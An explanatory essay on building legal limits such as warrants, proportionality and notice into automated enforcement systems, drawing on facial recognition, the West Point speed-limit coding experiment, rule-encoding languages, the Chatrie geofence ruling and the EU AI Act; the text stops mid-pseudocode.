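# Building due process and jurisdictional limits into automated enforcement, and testing whether they hold

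## What due process demands and what enforcement systems automate

An enforcement system is software that detects or identifies people or content, decides what to do about them, or acts against them for a body that enforces rules, with or without human involvement. Police forces use such systems to find wanted people in a crowd, border agencies use them to screen travellers, and online platforms use them to take down posts and close accounts. Some use artificial intelligence in the current sense of software trained on examples, while others apply a few fixed rules to readings from a sensor.

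Due process means the procedures an authority must follow before or after it acts against someone, such as authorisation, notice, a hearing and appeal. Legislators and judges developed these procedures with human officials in mind. An official can wait for a judge's signature, give reasons, and answer questions under oath. Software does none of this unless somebody builds it in, and some procedures are much harder to build in than others.

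### Detect, identify, decide, act

The phrase "automated enforcement" covers very different amounts of automation. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, split the work into surveillance, analysis and action. Surveillance ends once there are grounds to think that someone may have committed a crime. Analysis covers both finding out who it was and settling guilt, and action carries out the penalty. It helps to cut analysis in two, since machines now do a great deal of the finding out and much less of the settling. That leaves four steps:

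- Detect: notice an event, a person or an item that a rule may concern.
- Identify: establish who or what it is.
- Decide: settle whether the rule applies and what should follow.
- Act: stop, arrest, refuse, fine or remove.

A red-light camera system can automate enforcement from detecting the offence to posting the ticket. As Hartzog and colleagues describe it, a sensor fires when a car enters the junction after the light has changed, often with a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Software reads the number plate, looks up the registered owner, and prints and posts the ticket. An official may give the results a cursory check. This works because the offence is very simple and the ticket goes to the owner, whoever was driving.

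Most policing systems stop well short of that. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by in real time with a watchlist of people to look for. In London, officers compile a new watchlist for each deployment no more than 24 hours ahead and delete it straight afterwards, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The software detects a face and proposes an identity, and officers decide whether to approach and whether to arrest. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, more than three million faces passed the cameras in a year, and the system produced 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest.

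Figures for the year to September 2025, reported in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, show the gap between identifying and deciding. Police made 962 arrests after deployments, and the system wrongly flagged ten people. Four of the ten were never stopped. The other six were not arrested, but the error still led to an encounter with the police.

The EU plans to screen visitors who need no visa through a travel authorisation system called ETIAS. Software will compare each application with security and migration databases and a set of risk indicators. If it finds no match, the system will issue the authorisation with no human involvement. If it finds one, Article 26 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) requires staff at a national unit to process the application manually, so only a person can refuse it. A later measure, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex,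 provides for immediate notice to the applicant when a unit refuses. ETIAS has not yet launched. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported an indefinite delay in August, and Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) still gave no launch date in October.

In content moderation, software makes most of the decisions. YouTube's Content ID compares each upload with reference files from copyright holders. When it finds a match, it applies the action the copyright holder chose in advance: block the video, take its advertising revenue, or only track it. People get involved when the uploader disputes the claim. For harassment or hate speech, where the same words can be abuse or a quotation of abuse, platforms more often use software to flag posts and moderators to judge them.

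In this field, "autonomous" means that no person intervenes between the input and output of one or more consecutive steps. People still choose the offence, the watchlist and the settings, and people or institutions are responsible for the result. Outside traffic enforcement and online platforms, the typical system automates detection and identification and leaves the rest to staff.

That division can overstate the human's role. Under EU law, airlines pass the records of all their passengers to police authorities. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, describe how police use algorithms to search such databases for "suspicious" people. An automatic hit can lead to a stop and search. Austria alone had collected almost 24 million entries within the system's first couple of years. An officer makes the final decision, but only about people the software selected, and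 perhaps with little idea why it selected them. Karaiskou and Vavoula, in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, call such decisions in EU border systems, including ETIAS, "algorithm-assisted" and examine the difficulties they create for anyone seeking a remedy.

Hartzog and colleagues propose a conservation rule, under which whoever automates one part of enforcement should preserve or add human slowness and discretion in another. They reason that legislatures wrote many laws expecting officials to enforce them incompletely and with some leniency. No legal system imposes this as a general rule, but it explains why it matters so much where in the enforcement process a human is involved.

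### The limits, and whom they bind

Six kinds of limit recur in enforcement law. Some apply only to governments, while others also apply to private companies, mostly in Europe and mostly through ordinary legislation.

| Limit | What it demands | Does it reach private platforms? |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | Permission before the act. A warrant is permission for a specific search or arrest, which a judge or another independent authority gives in advance. | No |
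| Individual suspicion | Facts that point to this person or place. The US standard for an arrest or a warrant is probable cause: facts that make it reasonable to believe this person committed a crime or this place holds evidence. | No |
| Proportionality | A measure that suits a legitimate aim, intrudes no more than it needs to, and is not excessive compared with what it achieves. | In the EU, when a platform enforces its own terms |
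| Place, agency and purpose (jurisdictional limits) | The right authority, acting where it has power to act, for the purpose the law allows. | Purpose does, through EU data protection law |
| Notice | Telling the person what the authority is doing or has done, and on what grounds. | In the EU, as a statement of reasons |
| Appeal | A chance to contest the decision before someone who can reverse it. | In the EU, through a complaints procedure |

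Most due process requirements come from two legal traditions. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth extends the ban to the states. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, explains in Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026) that the core of the guarantee is meaningful notice and an opportunity to be heard. Courts decide how much of each a person gets by applying a balancing test case by case.

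Garrett illustrates the stakes with the case of Francisco Arteaga, whom police arrested as a robbery suspect after facial recognition software matched his image to surveillance footage. Arteaga was already in pre-trial detention when a court ordered prosecutors to disclose how the system worked and which database it had searched. He was detained for nearly four years in total and spent much of that time fighting for this information.

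The Fourth Amendment governs how the state gathers evidence and seizes people or things, and it applies earlier than due process does. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a search takes place when the government physically intrudes on a protected area to obtain information, or when it violates an expectation of privacy that society recognises as reasonable. A search must be reasonable, which ordinarily requires a warrant and probable cause, with some exceptions. If judges do not count a particular use of a camera or database as a search, these requirements do not apply to it.

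European courts, by contrast, find an interference with private life fairly readily and concentrate on whether the authority can justify it. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a public authority may interfere with private life only in accordance with the law and where this is necessary in a democratic society for one of the aims the article lists. The first condition requires more than a statutory basis. The rules must be clear enough for people to foresee roughly when officials will use the power, and they must limit the officials' discretion. Courts assess proportionality under the second condition. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a similar structure.

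Campaigners took the Metropolitan Police to court over its use of facial recognition in London. The police won, and they say the judges found clear, precise and effective safeguards in their policy. Although this is the winning side's summary, it shows that the dispute was about the policy's safeguards. An American court would first have had to decide whether scanning a face in a public street is a search.

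Both traditions developed around state power, which leaves a gap where private firms enforce rules. Katyal (2022) observes in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* that private companies often escape constitutional duties that bind government. An American platform that closes an account owes the user what its contract and ordinary statutes require, and the Fourth Amendment and the due process clauses impose no further duties.

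The government still owes people due process when it relies on a company's software. Katyal cites a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose annual funding from Medicaid, public health insurance mainly for people on low incomes, fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a vendor introduced a proprietary algorithm. A federal court accepted her due process claim because nobody could tell her which factors the algorithm used.

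The EU has narrowed the gap through legislation. Its Digital Services Act of 2022 requires platforms to explain restrictions to affected users, handle complaints, and apply their own terms proportionately. Its data protection law holds both companies and public bodies to the purposes for which they collected personal data. These duties are narrower than constitutional rights. For example, a platform doesn't need a judge's permission before it scans a post.

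### Citron's argument

Much of the present debate goes back to Danielle Citron's law review article *Technological Due Process* (2008), which starts from a distinction in American administrative law. An agency that acts against one person because of that person's circumstances owes them notice and a hearing, while an agency that makes a general rule need not hold individual hearings but must let the public comment on the proposal. Two Supreme Court tax cases mark the boundary. In *Londoner* (1908), the Court held that Denver property owners had a right to be heard because they faced a special tax based on their particular situations. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), it found no such right against an across-the-board tax.

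Software both makes rules and applies them to individual cases. A programmer who turns a regulation into code has to interpret it, and that interpretation then governs every case. If the interpretation is wrong, the agency has in effect made a new rule without giving the public a chance to comment. The people subject to the rule cannot see it, so they have little basis for challenging it in their own cases.

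Citron's main example is the system that Colorado introduced in 2004 to determine eligibility for Medicaid, food stamps and welfare. By April 2007 more than 900 incorrect rules had been written into its code. One of them denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that no law contained. The error rate for food stamps was about 2.9% before the launch and 7.4% a year after it, when the national rate was 5.5%.

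She then imagines a woman of sixty who has lost her flat, stayed two weeks with her sister and now sleeps on the street. Federal law counts the woman as homeless, which can raise her allowance, but the system does not classify her that way. A caseworker may have entered the facts about the sister wrongly, or the code may exclude anyone who has stayed with relatives. The result may also depend on whether the applicant was a "beggar", a question the system actually asked caseworkers although no federal or state policy required it. The woman needs a hearing if the facts are wrong, but if the rule is wrong, the public should have had a say in it. Because the system kept no record of which rules it had applied, she cannot find out which of these problems affected her case.

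Two of Citron's cases directly involve enforcement. A federal database that matched parents to unpaid child support sometimes identified the wrong people, and some of them learned of the alleged debt only after the state had taken money from their wages. The "No Fly" programme, which compares air travellers' names with a list of suspected terrorists, reportedly mislabelled about 1,500 travellers a week. Staff had discretion to dismiss a match, but Citron thinks this gave little protection, because staff tend to trust the computer (automation bias) and because the system provided no reasons that anyone could test.

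The rule-making half of her argument carries over quite well to policing, even though most of her evidence comes from welfare offices and an arrest, unlike a benefit calculation, usually still goes through an officer. The Metropolitan Police typically run facial recognition at a similarity threshold of 0.64, the score above which the system reports two faces as a possible match. Although the threshold looks like a technical setting, it works as a general rule, applied to everyone who walks past, for how close a resemblance must be before an officer looks into it.

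Bias matters more at scale. Adensamer and Klausner contrast the "retail bias" of one official with the "wholesale bias" of a shared system. A prejudiced caseworker who handles twelve cases a day for 250 days a year affects 3,000 people. The same prejudice in software that 300 caseworkers have to use affects up to 900,000 people, who can't avoid it by asking for a different caseworker.

Citron prefers automation where consistency matters more than discretion, or where human prejudice is the larger danger. She opposes it where the law lets people plead circumstances that a programmer could not have foreseen. For systems that remain automated, she wants audit trails of the facts and rules behind each decision, hearing officers who must explain any reliance on the computer, and, in most cases, published source code. Of these safeguards, published source code has lost the most usefulness. A patient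 reader could check the tables that contained Colorado's mistakes line by line, but a model that learned from examples may contain no line that states its rule. For this reason, Garrett argues that governments should use only models whose factors and weights people can inspect.

### Three separate questions

People arguing about whether a machine can respect due process often conflate three questions: whether anyone can write a legal limit precisely enough for software to apply it, whether engineers can make the system follow it, and whether an outsider can tell that it did.

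Under Colorado's written rule on homelessness, a stay in someone else's home counts as temporary for up to 90 days, but having a precise rule did not ensure that the software followed it. In hundreds of other instances, the software did not follow the law. Without audit trails, neither applicants nor caseworkers could check an individual case, and some of the faults lasted for years.

The difficulty with proportionality usually starts at the first question, because nobody has a formula for how much intrusion a given aim justifies. A duty to delete a watchlist after each deployment can be stated in one sentence and carried out with very little code, so its only difficulty is with the third question. A member of the public who walked past the camera has only the force's word that the list is gone, unless the system keeps an audit log (a record of who used it, when, on what data and for what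 stated reason) that someone outside the force can read.

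## Turning legal rules into code

A speed limit is about as precise as law gets. "No one may drive faster than 30 mph on this road" contains a number, and a sensor can measure what the number refers to. Even so, a programmer who turns the sentence into software has to settle several things it leaves open:

- Definitions: whether "faster than 30" means a momentary reading or an average over some distance, and which vehicles count.
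- Gaps: how many offences a driver commits by going over the limit, dropping below it and going over it again.
- Exceptions: whether an ambulance may break the limit, and which provision wins if another law withdraws that exemption near schools.
- Defaults: what the program should do when a reading is missing, or when it can't tell whether the vehicle is an ambulance.

A police officer can settle unclear points in a rule as they come up, often without noticing, but a programmer has to settle them in advance and for everyone. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examined the regulation on tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers drive and rest. Software enforces these rules, so it must produce a result for every situation, including rare ones. The regulation was unclear in many places, which left programmers to decide what was lawful. The paper proposes that legislators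 write such laws with mathematical precision, and suggests that the algorithm could become the official law. The legal text and the code could then no longer differ, but any bug in the code would also become law.

Punctuation can make a legal rule ambiguous. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a 2017 American appeal that depended on a missing comma in Maine's overtime statute. The employer, a dairy, later settled with its drivers for $5 million. Anyone coding that statute before the ruling would have had to choose how to group its words, and people outside the project might not have known that there was a choice.

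Definitions also change. British law capped a moped's design speed at 30 mph in 1977, raised the cap to 50 in the 1990s and cut it to 45 in the late 2000s, according to *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021). Software has to apply the version in force on the day in question, which is much easier if the definition is written in one place. If a programmer instead writes it into every rule that uses the word, an amendment means finding and editing all of them. Wiles therefore separates norms that define a category, such as "moped" or "adult", from norms that oblige or permit people in that category to do something.

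Some departures from the law are mistakes. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) says that programmers embedded wrong rules in American public-benefits systems "more often by mistake or inattention". An outside observer may be unable to tell a mistake from a deliberate interpretation.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. The content of a rule, such as "drive at 65 mph or less", is set before anyone acts. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", gets its exact content afterwards, when a judge considers what the driver did in the circumstances. Eliot (2020), in *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives*, reviews the usual arguments for each. People can look up a rule, so they are more likely to comply with it. Standards are harder to predict but can cover conduct that nobody foresaw. Legislators cannot foresee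 everything, as Stanford Law School's *Aligning AI with Humans by Leveraging Law as Data* points out, and they often choose vague words on purpose. Wiles gives "reasonable", "good faith" and "material" as examples of terms that are deliberately hard to formalise.

Enforcement law is full of standards, such as probable cause and proportionality. Conventional software can't apply a word like "reasonable" directly, so someone has to replace it with a measurable condition, train a model on how people judged earlier cases, or send the case to a person. The first approach is common in policing. London's policy on police facial recognition, for example, turns part of a proportionality judgement into a list of conditions that software can check. A language-model agent can interpret a standard as it acts, but this only moves the choice of what the standard means from the programmer to the model.

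The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett think automation will eventually make the distinction between rules and standards unnecessary. In their scheme, as quoted by Eliot, the legislature states a goal, such as the best combination of safety and travel time. Machines then work out a specific rule for each situation, called a "micro-directive". For example, a driver with twelve years' experience might see a limit of 51.2 mph on the dashboard on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. Casey and Niblett expect such law to be more precise, more consistent and less biased.

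The driver would know what to do, but "the best combination of safety and travel time" does not specify how many minutes of travel are worth one injury. The machine needs that figure to produce 51.2, so whoever supplies it makes the law. Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives* describes a version in which the system is too complex for anyone to explain, yet prosecutors use a person's failure to follow a directive as evidence. Citron's objection to hidden rules in welfare software would then apply to every car journey.

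### One speed limit, 52 programs

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tested how much freedom a simple rule leaves programmers. They asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits, as Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* recounts. The programmers, computer science students at the US military academy at West Point, all received the same data: the speeds that a Toyota Prius's on-board computer recorded during an hour's commute, and the speed limits along the route. Each independently wrote a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets.

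The three groups each had two weeks but received different instructions. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), quoting the paper, reports that the first group had to implement "the letter of the law". The third worked from a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and also heard a spoken briefing on it. The quotation is garbled where it describes the second group's task, but that group probably had to code the law's intent. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) contrasts coding the letter of the law with coding its intent, which would tolerate minor violations.

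The number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. In their later article, Hartzog and colleagues wrote that the experiment showed how a typical driver could receive over 500 tickets in a one-hour trip. That commuting route had at most two police cars on any day, and often none. Some of the speeding wasn't the driver's doing, because on hills the car went over the limit with its cruise control set exactly to it.

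A two-minute drive is enough to show where the differences come from. Suppose the limit is 30 mph and a sensor takes a reading every ten seconds:

29, 31, 32, 30, 33, 37, 38, 34, 29, 31, 32, 30

| Interpretation of the limit | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above 30 is an offence | 8 |
| Each unbroken stretch above 30 is one offence | 3 |
| Each unbroken stretch above 35 is one offence, which allows a tolerance of 5 mph | 1 |

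All three interpretations are reasonable. The last is closest to ordinary policing, since most American officers allow 5 to 10 mph over the limit before they consider a ticket, according to Ars Technica. Under the first, the total depends on the equipment. A sensor that took a reading every second would produce something like 80 tickets for the same driving, while the other two totals would hardly change. A programmer could also write "30 or more" by mistake and get ten tickets from the first interpretation. That would be a bug, because driving at 30 is legal, but a driver who received only the tickets would have trouble telling it from a policy.

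The West Point programmers were students without legal training, so a vendor with a lawyer on staff might produce a narrower spread of results. But the programmers understood the number 30 and had exact data, and they still had to decide what counted as one offence and how much to tolerate. Robohub reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under the programs they had built, all said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a back door for herself.

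The researchers recommended a body that would set standards for automated enforcement, and code that outsiders can examine. They also warned against leaving the coding of law to contractors, because small details had such large effects that someone with rule-making authority should decide them.

### Writing down exceptions

Statutes tend to state a general rule and then qualify it, sometimes many pages later. A programmer using an ordinary programming language merges the rule and its exceptions into one long condition. The code may be correct, but a lawyer will struggle to match its lines to clauses in the statute, and an amendment to one clause may affect code in several places.

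Catala, a programming language that computer scientists in France developed with lawyers, keeps the statute's structure. Programmers put each piece of code next to the passage of law that it implements, and they mark exceptions as exceptions. To work out a result, the program checks the exceptions first:

1. If exactly one exception applies, its result replaces that of the general rule.
2. If none applies, the program uses the general rule, provided that the rule's own conditions hold.
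3. If two or more apply and nobody has ranked them, the program stops and reports a conflict.

The third step is especially useful for enforcement. When two exceptions conflict in a chain of ordinary if-statements, the program applies whichever one the programmer happened to put first. Catala instead reports the conflict so that someone can ask a lawyer.

France's tax code has been a test bed for this approach. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a language that follows the tax code clause by clause and is clean enough for mathematicians to prove things about its programs. Discover's *Programming Language Converts Laws Into 'Provably Correct' Computer Code* calls this kind of work "provably correct". Such a proof can show that the computer carries out the formal version of the law faithfully, but lawyers still have to judge whether that version means the same as the statute.

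Logicians have studied the same problem under the name of defeasible logic, in which one rule can defeat another. A small example needs three lines:

```
r1: over the limit       =>  offence
r2: on an emergency call =>  no offence
r2 defeats r1
```

Without the third line, an ambulance at 50 mph meets the conditions of both rules, and neither conclusion follows. Lawyers have general principles for ranking rules: a specific law overrides a general one, a later law overrides an earlier one, and a constitution overrides a statute. These principles can also conflict, as when an old specific law conflicts with a new general one, so somebody has to rank the principles too.

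Wiles uses a related system called input/output logic. Its basic unit is a pair, with conditions as the input and an obligation or permission as the output. A pair is neither true nor false, which suits commands such as "close the door", since they aren't true or false either. The difficulty is in chaining pairs together. Given "you should exercise daily" and "if you exercise daily, you should eat plenty", naive chaining gives "you should eat plenty", even for someone who never exercises. The repaired version keeps the two obligations together, so the result is "you should exercise and eat plenty".

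Duties that arise only after someone has broken a rule are harder to encode. Wiles cites an example from the literature in which a cottage must have no fence and no dog, but must have a fence and a warning sign if it does have a dog. Police have many duties like this, such as deleting data they should never have collected. Wiles's implementation does not handle them, and it cannot rank conflicting obligations.

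All these tools help encode the structure of the law but do very little to establish the facts. Hartzog and colleagues point out that many crimes allow a defence of necessity: a driver may speed to get someone to hospital, and a person under a restraining order may have no way home except over a bridge inside the forbidden area. A programmer can write the exception "unless necessary to prevent a greater harm" in one line, but a roadside camera cannot detect that a passenger is having a heart attack. Tax has been the great success of computational law partly because the facts arrive as digitised numbers. Wiles notes that when tax software produces an illegal result, the cause is usually how people sorted real events into accounting categories before the calculation began.

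### Allowed unless forbidden, or forbidden unless allowed

Because the facts are often missing, the program's default matters. Wiles explores this with an imaginary robot guard dog called Fluffy, bought under a contract written as code. Fluffy must stop anyone who comes within 100 metres of the home at night, must stay within 200 metres of the home, and may use its taser if a condition is met. The program gives each rule a separate output. When a person is 80 metres away at night, it outputs obligations to stop the person and to stay in bounds and, if the taser's condition is met, a permission to use the taser. If there is no affirmative permission, it outputs "no permission". Wiles argues that a robot that might look for loopholes should treat everything not permitted as unauthorised.

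Here is a fuller version of such a permission, with its opposite underneath:

```
VERSION A: forbidden unless allowed
use_taser = FORBIDDEN
    unless person is within 100 m of home
       and it is night
       and a human operator has confirmed a threat

VERSION B: allowed unless forbidden
use_taser = ALLOWED
    unless person is a child
        or person has surrendered
```

If an adult breaks in at night and the operator confirms the threat, both versions allow the taser. They come apart in the cases that the drafters did not think of and in the cases where a fact is missing:

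| Situation | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| An adult delivers a parcel at noon | Forbidden | Allowed |
| The camera cannot tell whether the person is a child, and no operator is available | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A burglar breaks in while the operator's connection is down | Forbidden | Allowed |

Version A errs by failing to act, as with the burglar, while Version B errs by tasering the courier. Version A is clearly the better default for the use of force, because nobody can undo an electric shock. The same default would not suit speech, because people could publish almost nothing if a platform forbade every post that no rule expressly allowed.

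Under public law, private people may generally do what the law does not forbid, while a public authority needs a legal power before it acts against them. An enforcement system should therefore treat other people's conduct as allowed by default and its own actions as forbidden by default.

A restrictive default protects people only if the permissions added to it are narrow enough. Version A would let Fluffy taser a burglar who surrendered after the operator confirmed the threat, because the permission doesn't mention surrender. In Wiles's contract, the sentence "Fluffy may use its taser" has no conditions. The code adds an unspecified condition, which the test scenarios set to true or false by hand, so the demonstration doesn't show who or what would decide whether it is met in a real garden. It also doesn't define "stop", which could mean anything from a warning to a tackle. The rules only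 produce labels, and engineers still have to connect those to the motors and the taser in a way that Fluffy can't bypass.

Fluffy passes all five of Wiles's test scenarios, but they don't show that its time-of-day check works. The only daytime scenario puts the person 150 metres away, outside the 100-metre limit, so Fluffy would pass it even without the check.

### Language models as translators

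Formal rules are slow to write by hand. Wiles works with a sentence that requires anyone who is blond or not wearing a tie to leave the room. Its full logical form takes several lines of symbols, and Wiles doubts that any lawyer will ever write out such a formula. Language models are the obvious candidates to write these formulas.

Wiles tried this with the January 2024 version of GPT-4 and four English sentences. The model produced runnable code for all four, but in three cases the code had the wrong meaning:

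- For the sentence about ties and blond hair, it wrote a check that returned "true" for everyone. Alice, who wore a tie and was not blond, had to leave the room.
- For a rule that a secretary must write down whatever a manager is obliged to do, it never checked whether the person was a manager. Its own comment on one test correctly predicted "no obligation", and the program returned an obligation.
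- For a rule that a satellite must stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station, it measured distance along the Earth's surface. Two spacecraft 400 kilometres apart vertically would count as being in the same place.

Wiles accepted all three at the time and found the errors only while preparing the paper. In a warm-up exercise, the model had also called a function that did not exist, but that mistake was less harmful because the program would not run.

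The test had four sentences, one session and one judge, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so three out of four is not a useful estimate of how often today's models fail. Wiles expects newer ones to translate better. The kind of error is more informative than the rate. An enforcement program with the manager bug would act against people the law doesn't cover, and no error message would appear. Wiles suggests letting models draft the code, checking it with formal tools and test cases, and leaving disputes about meaning to people. A good test, like the Alice case, picks someone to whom the rule should not apply. Three of the model's four tests for that sentence expected "true", so a program that always returned "true" seemed to be working.

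### Is full enforcement desirable?

Even if the code is right and the sensors are accurate, the state shouldn't necessarily punish every violation. MIT Mobility Initiative researchers describe a Texas study of 39 million vehicle speeds, recorded in one week of November 2024. On roads with limits of 30 and 40 mph, about 43% of drivers were over the limit. A program that enforced the law exactly would ticket a large share of drivers.

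Hartzog and colleagues want to keep the leniency legislators expected. A person in the process can also consider circumstances the designers did not foresee. In Modesto, California, an officer who checked every ticket from the city's red-light cameras spent a few hours a day on about 40 cases and rejected around 20% of them. Sometimes the picture was too poor to identify the driver, a large vehicle hid the line, or the violation was too close to call. Iowa City went further and banned tickets from automatic systems unless an officer at the scene saw the violation and issued the ticket in person.

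They also argue that societies need some room for lawbreaking, and cite Gandhi and Martin Luther King. This is a serious argument about laws on protest, assembly and speech, where perfect enforcement could prevent a movement from starting, but it is much weaker for red lights. Robohub reports that at the 2013 conference Hartzog called perfect prevention even more troubling than perfect enforcement. A driver ticketed for speeding to the hospital can explain the emergency to a court, but a car that refuses to exceed the limit may get there too late.

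Better accuracy does not resolve this concern and may make it worse. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) considers searches that start from the details of a crime and can keep everyone's information from the police until the system finds a very probable culprit. Examples include DNA matching and facial recognition on footage of a crime. Such searches spare most innocent people, yet the article argues that they endanger society "precisely because they detect crime too well." It also predicts that governments will find them irresistible, because many communities suffer from unsolved crimes. Inefficient policing isn't much of a safeguard for those communities.

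The main reply to Hartzog and colleagues is that officers do not hand out leniency evenly. *Some bias is evident when ticketing speeders in Burlington, Vermont* (Brenneis, 2019) examines 4,089 speeding stops between 2012 and 2017 and reports that young drivers, male drivers and drivers from non-white minorities were more likely to get a ticket instead of a warning. The data cover only drivers the police had already stopped, so they would miss any bias in whom officers chose to stop. Hartzog and colleagues accept the general point, citing the law professor Elizabeth Joh, who notes that police often use a traffic stop as a pretext to look for evidence of other crimes. Widespread automated traffic enforcement would remove many of those stops.

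The two sides are partly talking about different things, because leniency does not require an officer's discretion. A published tolerance of 5 mph, written into the code, forgives every driver by the same amount. It would cover speeding caused by hills or cruise control, and most of the 500 tickets. It would not help a driver on the way to hospital, who needs a person to consider the circumstances. That person can do so after the ticket is issued, when the decision is recorded in writing and someone can check whether some groups get more leniency than others. Combining the tolerance with later review looks better than Iowa City's rule, which brings back the roadside encounter and all its discretion.

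Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2023), in *Search and Seizure Budgets*, propose another way to limit enforcement, by capping how many searches and seizures police may carry out in a given period. Software could easily enforce such a cap, and it would still apply however much the sensors improved. But a cap limits only the number of searches and seizures, so if officers still choose whom to search or seize, the pattern in Burlington could continue.

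## Warrants: making a system wait for authorisation

"Do not open this record without a warrant" is harder to code than it looks, even though the program has only one condition to check. Judges first have to settle which uses of a database count as a search, and a genuine warrant can still be invalid. Much also depends on what the program accepts as proof that a warrant exists.

### Chatrie and the geofence warrant

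An armed robber took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019. Camera footage showed him apparently talking on a phone, but the police could not identify him. They applied for a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about every phone inside a given boundary around the time of a crime. Police seek most warrants when they already have a suspect or an address, but they can use a geofence warrant to find a suspect from the place and time of a crime.

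The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes what happened next:

1. Google produced location data, without names, for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. There were 19 users.
2. The police picked nine of them. Google supplied the movements of those nine over two hours, inside and outside the boundary, still without names.
3. The police picked three, and Google supplied their names and phone numbers. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight after it.

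A magistrate approved the whole procedure at the start, and the police then chose the nine and the three themselves.

The government argued that the police had not needed a warrant, because getting two hours of data from Google was not a search. On 29 June 2026 the Court rejected this by six votes to three. Justice Kagan's opinion builds on *Carpenter* (2018), in which the Court held that police carry out a search when they obtain a phone's cell-site records from the carrier. Those records placed Carpenter within an area of one-eighth to four square miles, about 101 times a day. Google's Location History placed a phone to within about 20 metres, on average 720 times a day.

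The government said that two hours was too short to reveal much. The Court replied that the Fourth Amendment's protection does not depend on how much information the police take, and that even brief tracking can expose someone's religious, political or sexual life. The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their expectation of privacy in information they give to somebody else, such as a bank. It argued that the doctrine applied because Chatrie had switched Location History on. The Court noted that Google repeatedly prompted users to turn it on, warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, and did not mention in that prompt that the data might go to the government. More generally, the Court held that people do not give up their privacy by doing ordinary things with a phone.

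A search must still be reasonable, and the Court left the federal appeals court in Richmond to decide whether this one was. Besides probable cause, the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to "particularly" describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized, which lawyers call the particularity requirement (Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*).

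Geofence warrants fit both conditions badly. The police had good reason to think that Google's database held a trace of the robber, but no reason to suspect most of the 19 people whose movements they received. The warrant looks sound if probable cause only has to point to the database, but hardly any geofence warrant could pass if it has to point to each person. On particularity, the warrant told officers to compare the data with the known facts of the crime but left the choice of people to them. According to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), Justice Jackson would have found a violation because no judicial official supervised this narrowing. The trial judge had already found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, in a separate case, the federal appeals court in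 New Orleans held that the Constitution prohibits geofence warrants altogether.

Chatrie may gain nothing from winning. American courts often exclude evidence from an unlawful search, but they make an exception when officers relied on a warrant in good faith, and the UNC School of Government expects that exception to apply in his case. The ruling matters more for other databases, since many apps still collect locations and police also use warrants to ask Google who typed a particular search term.

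Justice Jackson's objection is easy to turn into a design requirement. The system would release the two-hour data only after a judge had signed a second authorisation listing the nine devices, and the names only after a judge had signed a third. The protocol Google had worked out with law enforcement didn't require these further authorisations.

In July 2025 Google went much further and moved Location History from its servers to users' devices. It says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. It received more than 11,000 geofence warrants in 2020. Not holding the data is the strictest control, but it blocks lawful searches as well as unlawful ones.

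### Live facial recognition under the EU's AI Act

The EU has dealt with live facial recognition by statute. Its AI Act of 2024 bans police from identifying people remotely and in real time in publicly accessible spaces, except for three purposes:

- to find specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
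- to locate or identify a suspect in one of the serious crimes the Act lists, if the maximum sentence under national law is at least four years in prison.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that member states may choose whether to use these exceptions. Police in a country that has passed no law on the subject cannot use them. The ban has applied since February 2025, unlike the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which the EU has delayed.

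Before a deployment, police must assess its effect on fundamental rights and limit when and where it runs and whom it looks for, as *Prohibited AI Practices* explains. They then send a reasoned request to a court or an independent administrative authority. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, each use needs its own authorisation, and the authority's decision is binding. The authority may approve only what is necessary and proportionate.

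There is an exception for urgent cases. The European Commission's *Recital 35* limits it to situations where the need makes it "effectively and objectively impossible" to get authorisation first. Police may then start at once, but must request authorisation without undue delay and within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, *Article 5* requires them to stop immediately and delete the data, results and outputs.

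Software could enforce most of this:

```
may_start = authorisation covers this time, place and watchlist
            or (officer declares urgency and records why)

24 hours after an urgent start:  stop if nobody has requested authorisation
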